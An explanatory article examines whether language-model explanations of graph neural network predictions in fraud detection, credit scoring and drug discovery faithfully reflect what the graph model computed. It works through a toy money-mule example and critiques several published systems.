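# Language-model explanations of graph-model decisions: are they faithful to what the model computed?

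## What is a graph model, and why ask a language model to explain it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that scores a person, an account or a molecule partly by its connections. Banks and payment companies use GNNs to look for fraud and to predict which borrowers will stop paying. Chemists use them to choose which molecules are worth testing. The output is usually a single number, which is not much use to a customer who wants to know why the bank froze her account, or to an investigator deciding whether the freeze should stand. Since about 2024, researchers have been using large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, to explain these scores. The language model receives technical evidence about the score and turns it into a paragraph of ordinary prose.

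The language model's explanation usually reads well, but it can still be wrong about the graph model. It can name a factor the graph model didn't use, get the direction of a factor's effect backwards, or leave out the factor that mattered most. Understanding how these errors happen requires knowing roughly how a graph model computes its number.

### From links to a score

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which stand for the links between them. In a payment network, the nodes may be accounts and the edges transfers; in a molecule, they are atoms and chemical bonds. A graph can have several kinds of node. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (Yang and Vasistha, 2026) turns a consumer lender's records into a graph of about 31 million nodes, in which each customer, earlier loan application and instalment payment has its own node.

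Graph models are useful because some facts exist only in the links. A ring of fraudsters with 500 stolen card numbers can keep the spending on each card within normal bounds, so a system that scores one transaction at a time may let all of it through. The payments news site PYMNTS, in *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges*, gives the example of a $47 gas station purchase. The purchase looks ordinary on its own, but the phone used to make it also appears in 60 other disputed charges the same week.

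The procedure that brings the links into the score goes by the name of message passing. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In one round, the model takes the lists of a node's neighbours, squeezes them into a single list, and combines that with the node's own list to get a new one. In Yang and Vasistha's model the squeezing is a plain average. Leaving aside that they keep a separate average for each type of link, a round looks like this:

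new list of v = σ( W × [ list of v, average of the neighbours' lists ] )

Here v is the node, the square brackets mean that the two lists are joined end to end, W is a table of weights learned in training, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After one round a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours. A last step turns the finished list, called an embedding, into a score.

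Graph models differ in how they use neighbours. Some average over them, which treats them all alike. The model in *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens* (García-Ortegón, Seal and colleagues, 2025) instead learns how much weight to give each neighbouring atom, and takes the type of bond into account. On very large graphs, a model may use only a sample of the neighbours. *Representation Learning on Large Non-Bipartite Transaction Networks using GraphSAGE* (Tare, Rattasits and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with payment data from the British bank NatWest, because a supermarket can have thousands of customers and averaging over all of them takes too long.

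An invented case is small enough to work by hand. Account A exchanges money with three other accounts, B, C and D. For each account the bank knows the pass-through ratio: the share of incoming money that the holder sends on within a day. A high ratio is a warning sign, since a money mule (someone who lets criminals move money through their account) rarely leaves it sitting there. The model does one round of averaging and computes

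s = −3 + 2 × (A's ratio) + 6 × (mean of the neighbours' ratios)

The model also receives the account's age, but gives it a weight of zero. The neighbours' mean is 0.6, so s = −3 + 1.0 + 3.6 = 1.6. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns this into a fraud probability of 0.83, and the bank flags anything above 0.5.

Because the formula only adds things up, it splits cleanly into contributions:

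| Account | Pass-through ratio | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 6 × 0.9 / 3 = 1.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 6 × 0.8 / 3 = 1.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 6 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.2 |

The four contributions add up to 4.6, and the constant of −3 brings the total down to 1.6. Each contribution is relative to a ratio of zero, so B's 1.8 is how much higher the total is than if B had passed nothing on. Deleting B from the graph would give a different result, because the mean would then cover only two accounts. A's own behaviour would not have been enough, because if B, C and D had all had ratios of zero, s would have been −2 and the probability 0.12.

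Real models are harder to interpret. Tare and colleagues describe each NatWest account with an embedding of 32 unnamed numbers, and most GNNs apply the non-linear function σ to their lists at every round. The formula then no longer gives the contributions directly, so someone has to estimate them.

### Graph models at work

The NatWest graph covers a single week of transactions and has over 10 million nodes and over 100 million edges. In an experiment on the bank's data, Tare and colleagues added the graph's embeddings to a model for catching money mules. The share of true mules among the 20 highest-scored accounts rose by 57.1% relative to the same model without the embeddings, and the share among the top 200 rose by 11.1%. Weixin Pay, the payment service inside the Chinese app WeChat, has put a graph model for credit risk into production. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay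 with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) reports that the model separated risky from safe inactive users 4.06% better than the model it ran against, on a standard statistic, and 5.41% better when users were weighted by the money involved.

For business loans, the network links buyers and sellers. *DefaultGNN* (2026) combined its graph model's scores with those of Techfin Ratings, a licensed credit rating agency, and simulated a lender's cutoff. The share of sole proprietors who would get credit rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, while the default rate among those approved fell slightly, from 0.14% to 0.11%. No lender approved anyone on this basis, but the result suggests how many applicants' outcomes could depend on who they trade with.

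Drug researchers use the same kind of model on molecules. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used GNNs to score more than 45 million chemical fragments for activity against two bacteria. After further computer design, the team made 24 compounds, seven of which worked. Anahtar told Foster in *AI helps uncover new antibiotic candidates against drug-resistant gonorrhea* that the group also used the same gonorrhoea model to search existing chemicals. That search covered about six million compounds and found two promising ones, Boettner reports in *Machine-learning how to overcome antibiotic-resistant gonorrhea*. García-Ortegón and colleagues screened over a billion compounds and shortlisted 156; 54% showed activity against *E. coli* in the laboratory.

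In finance, the GNN seldom makes the final prediction, which matters when explaining the result. Yang and Vasistha found that a GNN alone added little to gradient-boosted trees, a method that sums many small decision trees over an ordinary table of customer data. The table plus the GNN's embeddings did best. Diaconu and Pele (2026), in *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection*, likewise report that boosted trees ranked fraud better than a graph model did on a public dataset, though the trees could not describe the relations between transactions. So a common arrangement is to feed the embeddings into the boosted trees as extra columns. NVIDIA offers banks a reference design of this kind, and its *Supercharging Fraud Detection in Financial Services with Graph Neural Networks (Updated)* (2024) lists "the explainability of decision trees" among the advantages.

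That advantage is real for columns such as income or purchase amount, but it mostly disappears for the embedding columns. A tree that splits on whether column 17 exceeds 0.4 is easy to follow, but an investigator learns nothing from it. *GraphFAS* (2026), which describes a system at the payment company Alipay, reports that GNN embeddings often lack a meaning that risk analysts can check. It selects explicit graph features instead.

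### What a graph explainer returns

A graph explainer is an algorithm that estimates which nodes, edges and features mattered for one prediction of a graph model. GNNExplainer was the first for GNNs and is still a standard choice. It searches for a small part of the graph and a subset of the features that together carry as much information as possible about the model's prediction. The selected part of the graph is called the explanatory subgraph, and each feature gets an importance score.

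Another approach, used by Diaconu and Pele, is to remove edges and nodes and record how the output changes. CF-GNNExplainer looks for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest set of edges whose deletion would flip the prediction. For molecules, an explainer's output can be a chemical substructure. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Wong and colleagues found a new class of antibiotics by extracting the substructures behind a GNN's predictions. A chemist can use a highlighted substructure, which is already close to being an explanation.

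In other cases the output is harder to understand. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) applied GNNExplainer to a model that predicts whether a professional basketball player earns more than the median salary, based on his statistics and his Twitter connections to other players. The model predicted a high salary for player 57. GNNExplainer returned a drawing of numbered dots, with darker lines for more important connections, and a list of feature scores that begins with "Power Forward-Center Position" at 0.615, "Small Forward Position" at 0.599 and "Games Played" at 0.561.

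A reader has to know quite a lot to make use of this. The 0.615 has no unit, and because it has no sign, a reader can't tell whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down. The heaviest connection leads to node 62, a player with a low salary, and nothing in the drawing or the scores shows why that should support a prediction of a high one. The picture also leaves out most of the graph, which has 400 players with an average of more than fifty connections each. Cedro and Martens show seven nodes and seven features because of an old theory that people can hold about seven things in mind.

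Explaining account A the same way would give a bank customer four dots, three lines and perhaps the numbers 1.8, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2. An investigator with some training might work out from these that B and C are the accounts to look at. The customer would not, and even if she did, B and C would mean nothing to her.

Several papers, including *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) and *GnnXemplar* (2025), describe subgraphs as unreadable for ordinary users. *GnnXemplar* reports that the 60 participants in its user study preferred text to pictures of subgraphs. These papers all propose text as the remedy, so they have a reason to describe the pictures as bad. But Alipay's engineers, who had no language model to promote, came to a similar view of embeddings. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that banks also face outside pressure, because controls against fraud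 and money laundering have to produce decisions that an auditor can follow. This limits how freely a bank can use an opaque model.

These systems are already promoted as if the problem were solved. PYMNTS writes that NVIDIA's system lets an investigator see that a transaction looked suspicious because, for instance, the device matched three others in an active cluster of disputes. On its own product page, NVIDIA promises only fraud scores and Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. For account A, with ratios of zero as the baseline, the Shapley values would be exactly the four contributions in the table. Those numbers still have to be turned into a sentence like the one about the device and the dispute cluster, and at a bank with thousands of alerts, a language model is the obvious candidate to write it.

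### Where the explanation can go wrong

The full route from the computation to a person's understanding of it runs

graph model → graph explainer → prompt → narrative → reader

The prompt is the text the language model receives, and the narrative is the explanation it writes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what the graph model actually used to reach its output, and it can be lost at every step of the process.

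The explainer estimates how much each part of the graph contributed to the score, and its estimate can be wrong. If it mistakenly gave most of the weight to the edge between A and D, a language model that reported this accurately would give a false account of the fraud model, and comparing the narrative with the explainer's output would not reveal the error. When a GNN feeds its embeddings into boosted trees, the explainer has to trace the score back through two models, which adds another chance of error.

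Next, a person decides what goes in the prompt. Cedro and Martens give the language model the explainer's output, the prediction, a description of the dataset, and the feature values of the player and the other nodes in the subgraph. The language model needs these values to write, for example, that the player is 200.66 cm tall. But including them means that the prompt can contain facts that played no part in the prediction. A prompt for account A written this way would mention the account's age. Someone who trimmed the evidence to save space might also remove information the explanation needs, for example by keeping the neighbours' names but dropping their contributions.

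The language model then writes the narrative, drawing on what it has already learned about the subject. The narrative that Cedro and Martens print for player 57 calls his position as a Small Forward central and adds that players in this position "often command higher salaries". GNNExplainer's scores contain nothing about what players in a position usually earn. The narrative also never mentions the feature Power Forward-Center. This is a small omission in a toy problem, but GNNExplainer ranked that feature first. Presumably the player is not a Power Forward-Center, in which case the graph model used the absence of a trait, which is hard to fit into a story.

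The last arrow represents the reader's interpretation of the explanation. "The model flagged A because of its links to B and C" describes a calculation, but a customer may well take it to mean that B and C are criminals, which the model has not established, or that the bank suspects her of working with them. Careful wording can prevent only some of these misreadings.

A check at one arrow covers only that arrow. Even if the narrative agrees with the prompt, the explainer may have been wrong, or the prompt may have left out the explainer's main finding.

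### Faithful and plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Readers may believe an explanation for reasons unrelated to the model. *GnnXemplar* makes a related distinction, requiring explanations of GNNs to be faithful to the model's decision process and, separately, interpretable to humans. An interpretable explanation is one that people can follow, which is different from finding it convincing.

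Here is a faithful narrative for account A: "The model flagged A mainly because B and C, two accounts that exchange money with it, forward 90% and 80% of what they receive within a day. A's own figure of 50% counted for less, and D's counted for very little. The account's age had no effect."

And here is a plausible one: "A was flagged because it is a new account linked to D."

Suppose A really is new. Then both facts in the second version are true, and an investigator could confirm them. But as an explanation, it is almost entirely false. Account age has a weight of zero, and D contributes only 0.2 of the 4.6 points that raised the score, about 4%. B and C together contribute about three quarters, but the explanation omits them. Many readers might still prefer it because it is short and they already know that fraudsters open new accounts.

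People would also act on the explanation. The investigator would look into D, the least suspicious of the three neighbours, find nothing, and perhaps close the case without looking into B or C. The customer would conclude that she only needs to wait until her account is older, or that she should stop dealing with D. Waiting would change nothing, and cutting off D would raise her score, because D's low ratio pulls down the neighbours' average.

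We can't tell which kind a narrative is by asking readers what they think of it. Cedro and Martens had 20 researchers and practitioners rate explanations on eight questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable, satisfying or convincing. The questions are reasonable, but none would have revealed the error in the sentence about the new account, because the answers depend on the reader's impression and the error is a mismatch between the text and the formula.

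An explanation can also be faithful but sound terrible. The NatWest embeddings are built only from payments, but Tare and colleagues found that they group accounts by region, with Belfast in a tight cluster of its own, and to some extent by the holder's age. Their paper doesn't show that the mule detector relied on these groupings. If a detector did, a faithful narrative would have to state that an account scored high partly because its holder shops and pays in the same places as certain other people. A customer might find that outrageous, and the bank would be reluctant to put it in writing. The compliance officer would still need to know it, and a narrative about sudden large transfers would leave it out.

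## How do language models produce explanations of graph models?

A language model can't directly observe a graph model's computation. Its explanation of a score draws either on the evidence it is given or on what it learned in training about fraud, basketball or chemistry. The designs that researchers have proposed since 2024 differ mainly in what evidence they give the language model.

The input and the score are not enough. Two models can reach the same score by different routes, which is why *From Nodes to Narratives* calls it "theoretically wrong" to explain a GNN from its input and prediction alone. Account A shows the problem. The fraud model gave A a total of 1.6, mostly because of its neighbours. Suppose the bank replaces it with a model that ignores the neighbours:

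s = −3 + 9.2 × (A's ratio)

A's ratio is 0.5, so s is again 1.6 and the fraud probability is again 0.83. The explanation "The model flagged A mainly because of B and C" is true of the old model but false of the new one. A language model that receives only the bank's records and the number 0.83 cannot determine which model it is explaining. It needs evidence that differs between the two, so the pair is a useful test of any design.

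### Narrating an explainer's output

The most direct method is to give a language model a graph explainer's output and ask for a prose explanation. Cedro and Martens built GraphXAIN this way. Their GNN predicts whether a basketball player is a high earner. GNNExplainer analyses the prediction for one player, a program inserts the results into a fixed prompt, and GPT-4o uses the prompt to write a short explanation. The method requires no retraining and works with any explainer that returns a subgraph and feature scores.

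The prompt contains GNNExplainer's output, the prediction, the feature values and their percentiles, and a note of whether each player in the subgraph earns a high or low salary. Nineteen rules follow this information.

Some of the rules protect faithfulness. GPT-4o should start with the features that scored highest, and the reader should be able to work out the ranking from the text. Other rules can make the explanation less faithful. GPT-4o should interpret why a feature contributed "in a certain direction", for which it is encouraged to use outside knowledge, and it should tell an engaging story. It must not print the importance scores, so a reader needs the explainer's output to compare the story with the numbers.

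For account A, this design passes the test in principle. GNNExplainer should assign high weights to the links to B and C for the old model and negligible weights for its replacement. Whether it does so in practice depends on the explainer.

### One narrative, line by line

The GNN put player 57 in the high-salary group. The table sets GNNExplainer's seven top scores against the text that GPT-4o wrote.

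| Feature | Score | In the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Power Forward-Center position | 0.615 | absent |
| Small Forward position | 0.599 | "central to this prediction" |
| Games played | 0.561 | "heavily influenced the model" |
| Height | 0.530 | may help him adapt to several positions |
| Point Guard position | 0.462 | absent |
| Weight | 0.441 | absent |
| Two-point field goal attempts | 0.248 | absent |

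Leaving out Power Forward-Center breaks the rule about order. It also breaks a rule made for such cases, which requires GPT-4o to indicate whether a feature's presence or absence matters. The same goes for Point Guard, presumably another position that player 57 doesn't play.

GNNExplainer didn't produce the claim that small forwards "often command higher salaries". The prompt contains a related statistic, apparently the share of high earners who play in that position, but a large share could mean that the league has many small forwards. Two narratives about another player, number 379, suggest that GPT-4o was improvising. The GNN put him in the low-salary group, and in the first narrative GPT-4o wrote that small forward is "less frequently associated with a high salary". In the second, based on a larger subgraph, it called the position "a common role in the positive salary class" and reasoned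 that it therefore adds little to his value. All three texts concern the same GNN and league, and in each one the claim about small forwards fits the prediction.

The second half of player 57's narrative is about Twitter. GPT-4o acknowledges in a "though" clause that node 62, who has the heaviest link, has a low salary. It then suggests that "well-compensated peers" might have helped player 57, citing nodes 302, 233 and 26, who earn high salaries. But a GNN of this kind uses salary labels only as correct answers during training. It computes a player's score from features and links, so the salary labels in GPT-4o's prompt aren't inputs to that calculation. Node 62 may even have raised the score, if his statistics look like a high earner's. GPT-4o has those statistics but no information about how the GNN used them.

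Cedro and Martens also tried GraphXAIN on a GNN that predicts film ratings, and the narratives show the same flexibility. The GNN predicted a rating of 7.96 for *8½*, and the narrative connects the film's tiny box office revenue of $50,690 with "high artistic value". For *Amélie*, which got 7.92, the narrative treats revenue as a sign of commercial success, which also supports a high rating. GNNExplainer's scores have no sign, so they don't show whether revenue raised or lowered the prediction. GPT-4o is told only that revenue mattered and what the GNN predicted, and has to make up the connection.

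### Narratives and descriptions

Cedro and Martens would not count all of this as a fault, because they want more than a list of factors. They define an XAI (explainable AI) narrative as a structured, story-like account that relates the key features to each other in context, whereas an XAI description presents the same features as static facts without context. They prefer narratives, citing research that people without prior knowledge understand them faster and remember them better. The same research finds stories more persuasive, which is a drawback if the story is wrong.

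For comparison, they print a drier description of player 57, also written by a language model. It lists all seven features with their scores, so it doesn't omit Power Forward-Center. But it still contains invented directions of influence. GNNExplainer's output doesn't show that the number of games pushed the prediction towards a high salary, or that the Twitter subgraph "reinforces" the prediction, as the description claims.

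A narrative can correctly say which way each factor pushed a decision when the evidence includes that information. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example from tabular data, in which a model rates a loan applicant as a good credit risk. The evidence is a set of Shapley values, where positive values push towards bad risk. They are +0.13 for the loan amount, −0.12 for the applicant's age, −0.04 for renting her home, and −0.03 each for the purpose of the loan and her sex. One explanation, a description, lists these numbers in order without explaining the minus signs. The other, a narrative, says that the loan amount counted against her but the other four factors together outweighed it. This is correct, since those four total 0.22 towards good risk against 0.13 towards bad, and it is much easier to understand.

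Even so, the narrative adds a sequence that the Shapley values don't contain. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, and the other factors then build on one another. Shapley values are terms in a sum, so they have no order. The invented sequence does little harm with a loan application. It could do more in a graph, because a description of how one account's behaviour affected the next and then reached the customer would read like a report of events.

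The 2026 paper recommends narratives with a continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluent language and a varied vocabulary, and it proposes seven automatic measures of these qualities. One measures how much less predictable the text becomes to a language model when its sentences are shuffled. The result is 52% for the credit narrative and 40% for the description. The measure of cause and effect is based on a count of 19 markers such as "as a result" and "due to". None of the seven compares the text with the model it explains, so a narrative that gave the loan amount as the reason for the *good* rating would score about as well as the correct one. The experiments cover only tabular data, but the measures use only the text, so they would have the same weakness with graphs.

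### From basketball to fraud

Watson (2025), in *Explain First, Trust Later*, applied the same basic design to Bitcoin wallets. A graph model flags unusual wallets, and an explainer called GraphLIME assigns a weight to each of a wallet's features. An OpenAI model, which the paper doesn't name, receives the weights, the wallet's transaction statistics and a few worked examples. It has to interpret the weights and statistics, name a type of fraud if one fits, and say plainly if the behaviour looks normal.

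In the sample case, GraphLIME gives a weight of 0.994 to both the wallet's degree (its number of links) and the median amount received. It gives the total amount sent a weight of exactly zero. According to the statistics later in the prompt, the wallet received 5,159.84 bitcoin and sent the same amount.

The explanation begins with the two features that had high weights. It adds that the wallet sent out as much as it received, "which could indicate a quick turnover of funds", and concludes that the pattern fits money laundering. An investigator would probably find the matching amounts the most interesting fact in the explanation, but if GraphLIME is right, the total sent had no effect on the flag. The explanation also mentions "high degree centrality", although the wallet has five links and nothing in the prompt indicates that five is many. The language model seems to have mistaken the feature's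 high weight for a high value, despite a note in the prompt warning against this confusion. Watson concludes that the system produces "believable explanations", which is a claim about plausibility.

Newer fraud and credit systems supply better evidence. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a system for catching fraudulent business deposits that estimates how far a client's fraud probability would change if one of its transaction partners were missing from the graph. A language model puts these changes, along with Shapley values for the tabular features, into plain language for fraud officers. For account A under the old model, the numbers would be:

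| Account removed | Fraud probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.83 | – |
| B | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.96 | +0.12 |

Under the replacement model, every change would be zero, so a language model with this table could tell the two models apart. The table also shows the sign of each change. D lowered the score, so a language model that sees the table has much less reason to cite D as grounds for suspicion. *ChequeMark* prefers language models to fixed templates because they can adapt their phrasing to the pattern of fraud, but that freedom also produced the small forwards.

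*GraphCredit* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns a consumer lender's table into a graph whose extra nodes stand for occupations, places and loan purposes. It uses Bayesian smoothing, a statistical method, to estimate how risky each of a borrower's communities is, and a GNN combines these estimates with the borrower's own data to predict default. The system stores Shapley values and chains of graph evidence in a knowledge base, from which a language model retrieves material for a risk report. To be faithful, a report to an applicant may have to include the fact that other people in her line of work often default. In *FRACTION* (2026), by contrast, a language model opens the records of neighbouring accounts and gathers the evidence itself, so it is less clear that its text is about the fraud model.

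### Training a separate explainer

Cedro and Martens's system and Watson's both need an explainer for every new prediction. *GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) needs one only to train a language model, which then writes explanations without it. The method works on text-attributed graphs, whose nodes carry text. In one of the paper's datasets, the nodes are computer science papers, the edges are citations, and a GNN sorts the papers into seven fields.

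Pan and colleagues start training with what they call a saliency paragraph. An explainer scores each word in the paper and in the papers around it. A program drops any paper in which no word scores above some threshold and arranges the rest as a document, with direct neighbours as sections and their neighbours as subsections. Each word's score follows it in brackets, as in "decision(5.20) algorithms(7.18)". GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from July 2024, drafts explanations from this document.

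Pan and colleagues then score the drafts with three formulas, in which E is the explanation, R is the set of words the explainer identified as important, and ŷ is the GNN's prediction.

f_S = log [ P(R | E) / P(R) ]

f_F = log [ P(ŷ | E) / P(ŷ) ]

f_B = length of E / length of the input

The first formula measures how much the explanation helps in guessing the important words. The program blanks those words out of the input and uses a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to estimate their probability with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, f_S is log 4, or about 1.4. Because the right cutoff for "important" is unknown, the program tries different ones, for instance between zero and the top 30% of words. The second formula does the same for the prediction, after the program hides any mention of the label in the explanation. The third formula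 keeps the explanation short.

The next stage is a loop known as expert iteration. GPT-4o-mini writes a batch of explanations, and the program keeps 50 that rank in the top half on all three measures and trains GPT-4o-mini on them before the next batch. After five to ten rounds, the program uses the best explanations to train the final student model, Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At run time, the student receives the text of the graph and the GNN's prediction, but not the saliency scores.

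So the finished explainer has the same evidence that *From Nodes to Narratives* objects to. A student of this kind would write the same paragraph about account A for the old model and for its replacement. Pan and colleagues can reply that the student was trained on explanations of one GNN and so learned how it usually behaves. That is a fair point about typical cases, but it helps less with predictions that are unusual for that GNN, which an investigator most needs to understand.

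The GNN also has little influence on the grading. It contributes its prediction and, through the explainer, the list of important words. Neither formula reruns the GNN to check whether the explanation is correct. To score well on f_F, an explanation only has to make the label easy to guess. The false explanation "A was flagged because it is a new account linked to D" makes the label as easy to guess as the true explanation does.

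Pan and colleagues' prompts show how an explanation can shift towards what a reader expects. In their example prompt, the paper's scored words include "abstract" at 12.01, "algorithms" at 10.39 and "title" at 9.13. "Abstract" and "title" only label parts of the record, so the GNN was apparently reacting to something a reader would not consider a reason. A version of the prompt without scores includes an example explanation for the same paper based on "probabilistic" and "inference", and the instructions recommend words close in meaning to the predicted field.

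Another of their examples concerns a book whose text mentions Cambodia and whose neighbours are about Southeast Asia. The GNN labelled it Europe, probably by mistake, since the dataset has a category for Asia. The explanation defends this label by arguing that "cambodia", "year" and "translation" suggest cultural discussions relevant to Europe. Someone trying to find out why the GNN went wrong would learn nothing from it.

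### Putting the embeddings in the prompt

*From Nodes to Narratives* proposes a system named GSPELL. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026. GSPELL uses no graph explainer, on the grounds that a poor one would mislead the language model. Instead, it gives the language model the GNN's embeddings.

A language model converts each piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it, so GSPELL can insert its own lists in place of words in the prompt. A small network, the projector, produces them by turning a node's embedding into k lists of the right length. The best results came with k at about five. GSPELL trains only the projector and leaves the language model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the GNN unchanged.

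The projector learns from two losses, which it tries to make small. The context loss is

L_context = − average of cos( z_v , t_v )

where z_v is the mean of the k lists for node v, t_v is the language model's own representation of the node's text, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. This pulls the invented words towards the meaning of the real ones. The contrastive loss keeps the GNN's geometry: if the GNN places two products close together, their projected lists should also be close. The full objective is a weighted sum, β × L_context + (1 − β) × L_contrast. A variant called GSPELL+ adds a third term that ties the lists to the GNN's output for the node.

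The full prompt mixes ordinary instructions with these lists. In a published example about Amazon products, it contains the predicted category of product 160, Sports & Outdoors, and the question of whether each neighbouring product supports that classification. The projected embedding appears where a product's keywords would normally go. Llama's response is that product 3 seems to be a yoga mat or a resistance band, "given its mention of 'workout' and 'stretching'", and supports the classification, while product 4 looks like a protein powder or a vitamin and doesn't support it. The products with a "yes" make up the explanatory subgraph.

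Llama sometimes names products that aren't in the graph. GSPELL processes the neighbours in batches to limit this, then deletes any named node that doesn't exist in the graph. For account A, this filter would catch a sentence about a nonexistent account E, but not the claim that D supports the flag, because D is in the graph.

The embeddings carry information from inside the GNN, which is more than GraphNarrator's student gets. But they show how the GNN represents a node, not how much that node counted toward the prediction. GSPELL takes them from just before the GNN's final step. For account A, that embedding could consist of two numbers, A's own ratio of 0.5 and the neighbours' mean of 0.6. The old model multiplies them by 2 and 6, and its replacement multiplies them by 9.2 and 0. Both models have the same embedding and the same prediction, so Llama would receive the same prompt for each.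 Two real GNNs would usually differ in their embeddings too, but the example shows that GSPELL's own objection still partly applies to it.

The question in the prompt, whether a yoga mat fits the category Sports & Outdoors, adds to the difficulty because Llama could answer it without any GNN. *From Nodes to Narratives* acknowledges in its limitations section that the explanations may not reflect the true causes of a prediction and have no formal guarantee of faithfulness.

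*Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of generated explanations in general and changes the predictor instead. Its model maps a graph onto plain-language concepts and then predicts directly from them, so the explanation is part of the computation. This solves the problem for the prediction step, but matching a graph to the right concepts still depends on a language model.

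### Explaining by counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have flipped the prediction, so it doesn't need to measure how much each factor counted. Anyone with access to the model can confirm the explanation by making the change. For account A, deleting any single link does not remove the flag, but deleting the links to both B and C lowers the fraud probability to 0.20. Under the replacement model, no deletion makes any difference. The evidence differs between the two models, and the language model only has to report it.

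In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024) use language models to explain counterfactual changes to networks of scientific papers. Either CF-GNNExplainer finds links to delete, or a related program, CF-GNNFeatures, finds words to change in the papers. A language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family then receives the original and altered graphs as text. It fills in a form with basic facts, such as the paper's old and new categories and its neighbours, and explains the change.

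The explanations go wrong when they move from what changed to why it mattered. Cedro and Martens reprint three of them from Giorgi and colleagues' published results. In one, the GNN had classified paper 0 as "Theory". The counterfactual removes its link to paper 4, a "Case Based" paper, and paper 0 becomes "Case Based". This is odd, since losing a neighbour from a category would normally make that category less likely. According to the explanation, paper 0 is now free of the "Case Based" influence and "as a result" is "Case Based". The GNN doesn't use the categories of a paper's neighbours as input, yet another explanation attributes a paper's change of category to its neighbours' changes of category. Those changes are also effects of the edit.

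Cedro and Martens classify these texts as descriptions because they lack context and cause-effect relations. But the texts do make causal claims, and those are the faulty parts. Reporting only the deleted link and the new category would have been safer.

For molecules, He, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models*, reverse the order and generate the text before the counterfactual. GPT-4 reads a molecule's structure as a line of characters and fills in a template sentence saying that the molecule contains certain chemical groups, one of which "may be the most influential" for, say, AIDS treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes a similar sentence about an imaginary molecule that should get the opposite prediction. A separate network builds a molecule from this sentence and the GNN's embedding of the original molecule. The GNN scores the new molecule,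 and GPT-3.5 Turbo revises the sentence after receiving the molecule and its score.

The GNN takes part here by testing each proposed molecule, but that molecule need not contain the group named in the sentence. The statement about the most influential group in the original molecule comes from GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry. When GPT-4 identified the groups incorrectly, He and colleagues prompted it again until they got the answer they wanted.

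The method often produces impossible molecules. On all five datasets, it found a change that flipped the GNN's prediction for every molecule. Counting only chemically stable molecules, the success rate fell to 38% for predicting whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain, 31% and 4% on two toxicity datasets, 14% for mutations and 0.25% for AIDS treatment. Most competing methods did worse. An impossible molecule that flips the prediction still shows how the GNN behaves, which a developer might want to know, but a chemist can't do much with it.

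### What a stronger language model would change

The language models in these experiments are now old. The table gives the year of each system's first version and the evidence its language model receives at run time.

| System | Year | Language model | Evidence about the GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedro and Martens | 2024 | GPT-4o | subgraph and feature scores |
| Watson | 2025 | an OpenAI model | feature weights |
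| Pan and colleagues | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | the prediction only |
| *From Nodes to Narratives* | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | embeddings and the prediction |
| Giorgi and colleagues | 2024 | Qwen2.5, up to 14B | a change that flips the prediction |
| He and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo | scores for proposed molecules |

Giorgi and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, never correctly identified the paper the explanation was about. The largest, with 14 billion, did so in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of counterfactual, and correctly listed that paper's neighbours in the altered graph in 50% to 76%. All of these answers were in the prompt, so these were reading errors, and a current model should make far fewer of them.

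A language model that reads the prompt more accurately still can't recover evidence the prompt leaves out. GNNExplainer's scores are unsigned, so no language model can determine from them whether playing many games raised or lowered player 57's prediction. If prompted for a reason anyway, a model with more knowledge of basketball will give a more convincing one.

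## Does the text explain the model's decision, or only the case?

An investigator can ask why the model flagged an account or what is suspicious about the account, and the two questions can have different answers. For example, account A's neighbours B and C pass money on quickly, which is suspicious whichever model the bank runs, so it helps justify the label. But it explains only the old model's computation, not its replacement's.

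Some systems aim only to justify a decision. They give a language model the records and a finished risk label and ask it to write up the case. *FRACTION*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the National University of Singapore, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and two other universities, describes one such system in detail.

### From a label to a case report

In *FRACTION*, the label is "an input to explain instead of the prediction target". The language model starts with the full record of one review or company, a "yes" or "no" risk label, and up to 100 direct neighbours for each type of link, with the first 220 characters of each neighbour's text.

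The language model has three tools for reading further. It can open the full text of chosen neighbours, open their text up to a chosen length, or check a text's length before opening it. It has ten rounds and can open up to 100 neighbours. Then it writes a case report in the format ByteDance uses, with a summary, sections on the content, the features and the graph, and an overall assessment. Replacing the tools with a fixed prompt lowered scores more than any other change the researchers tried.

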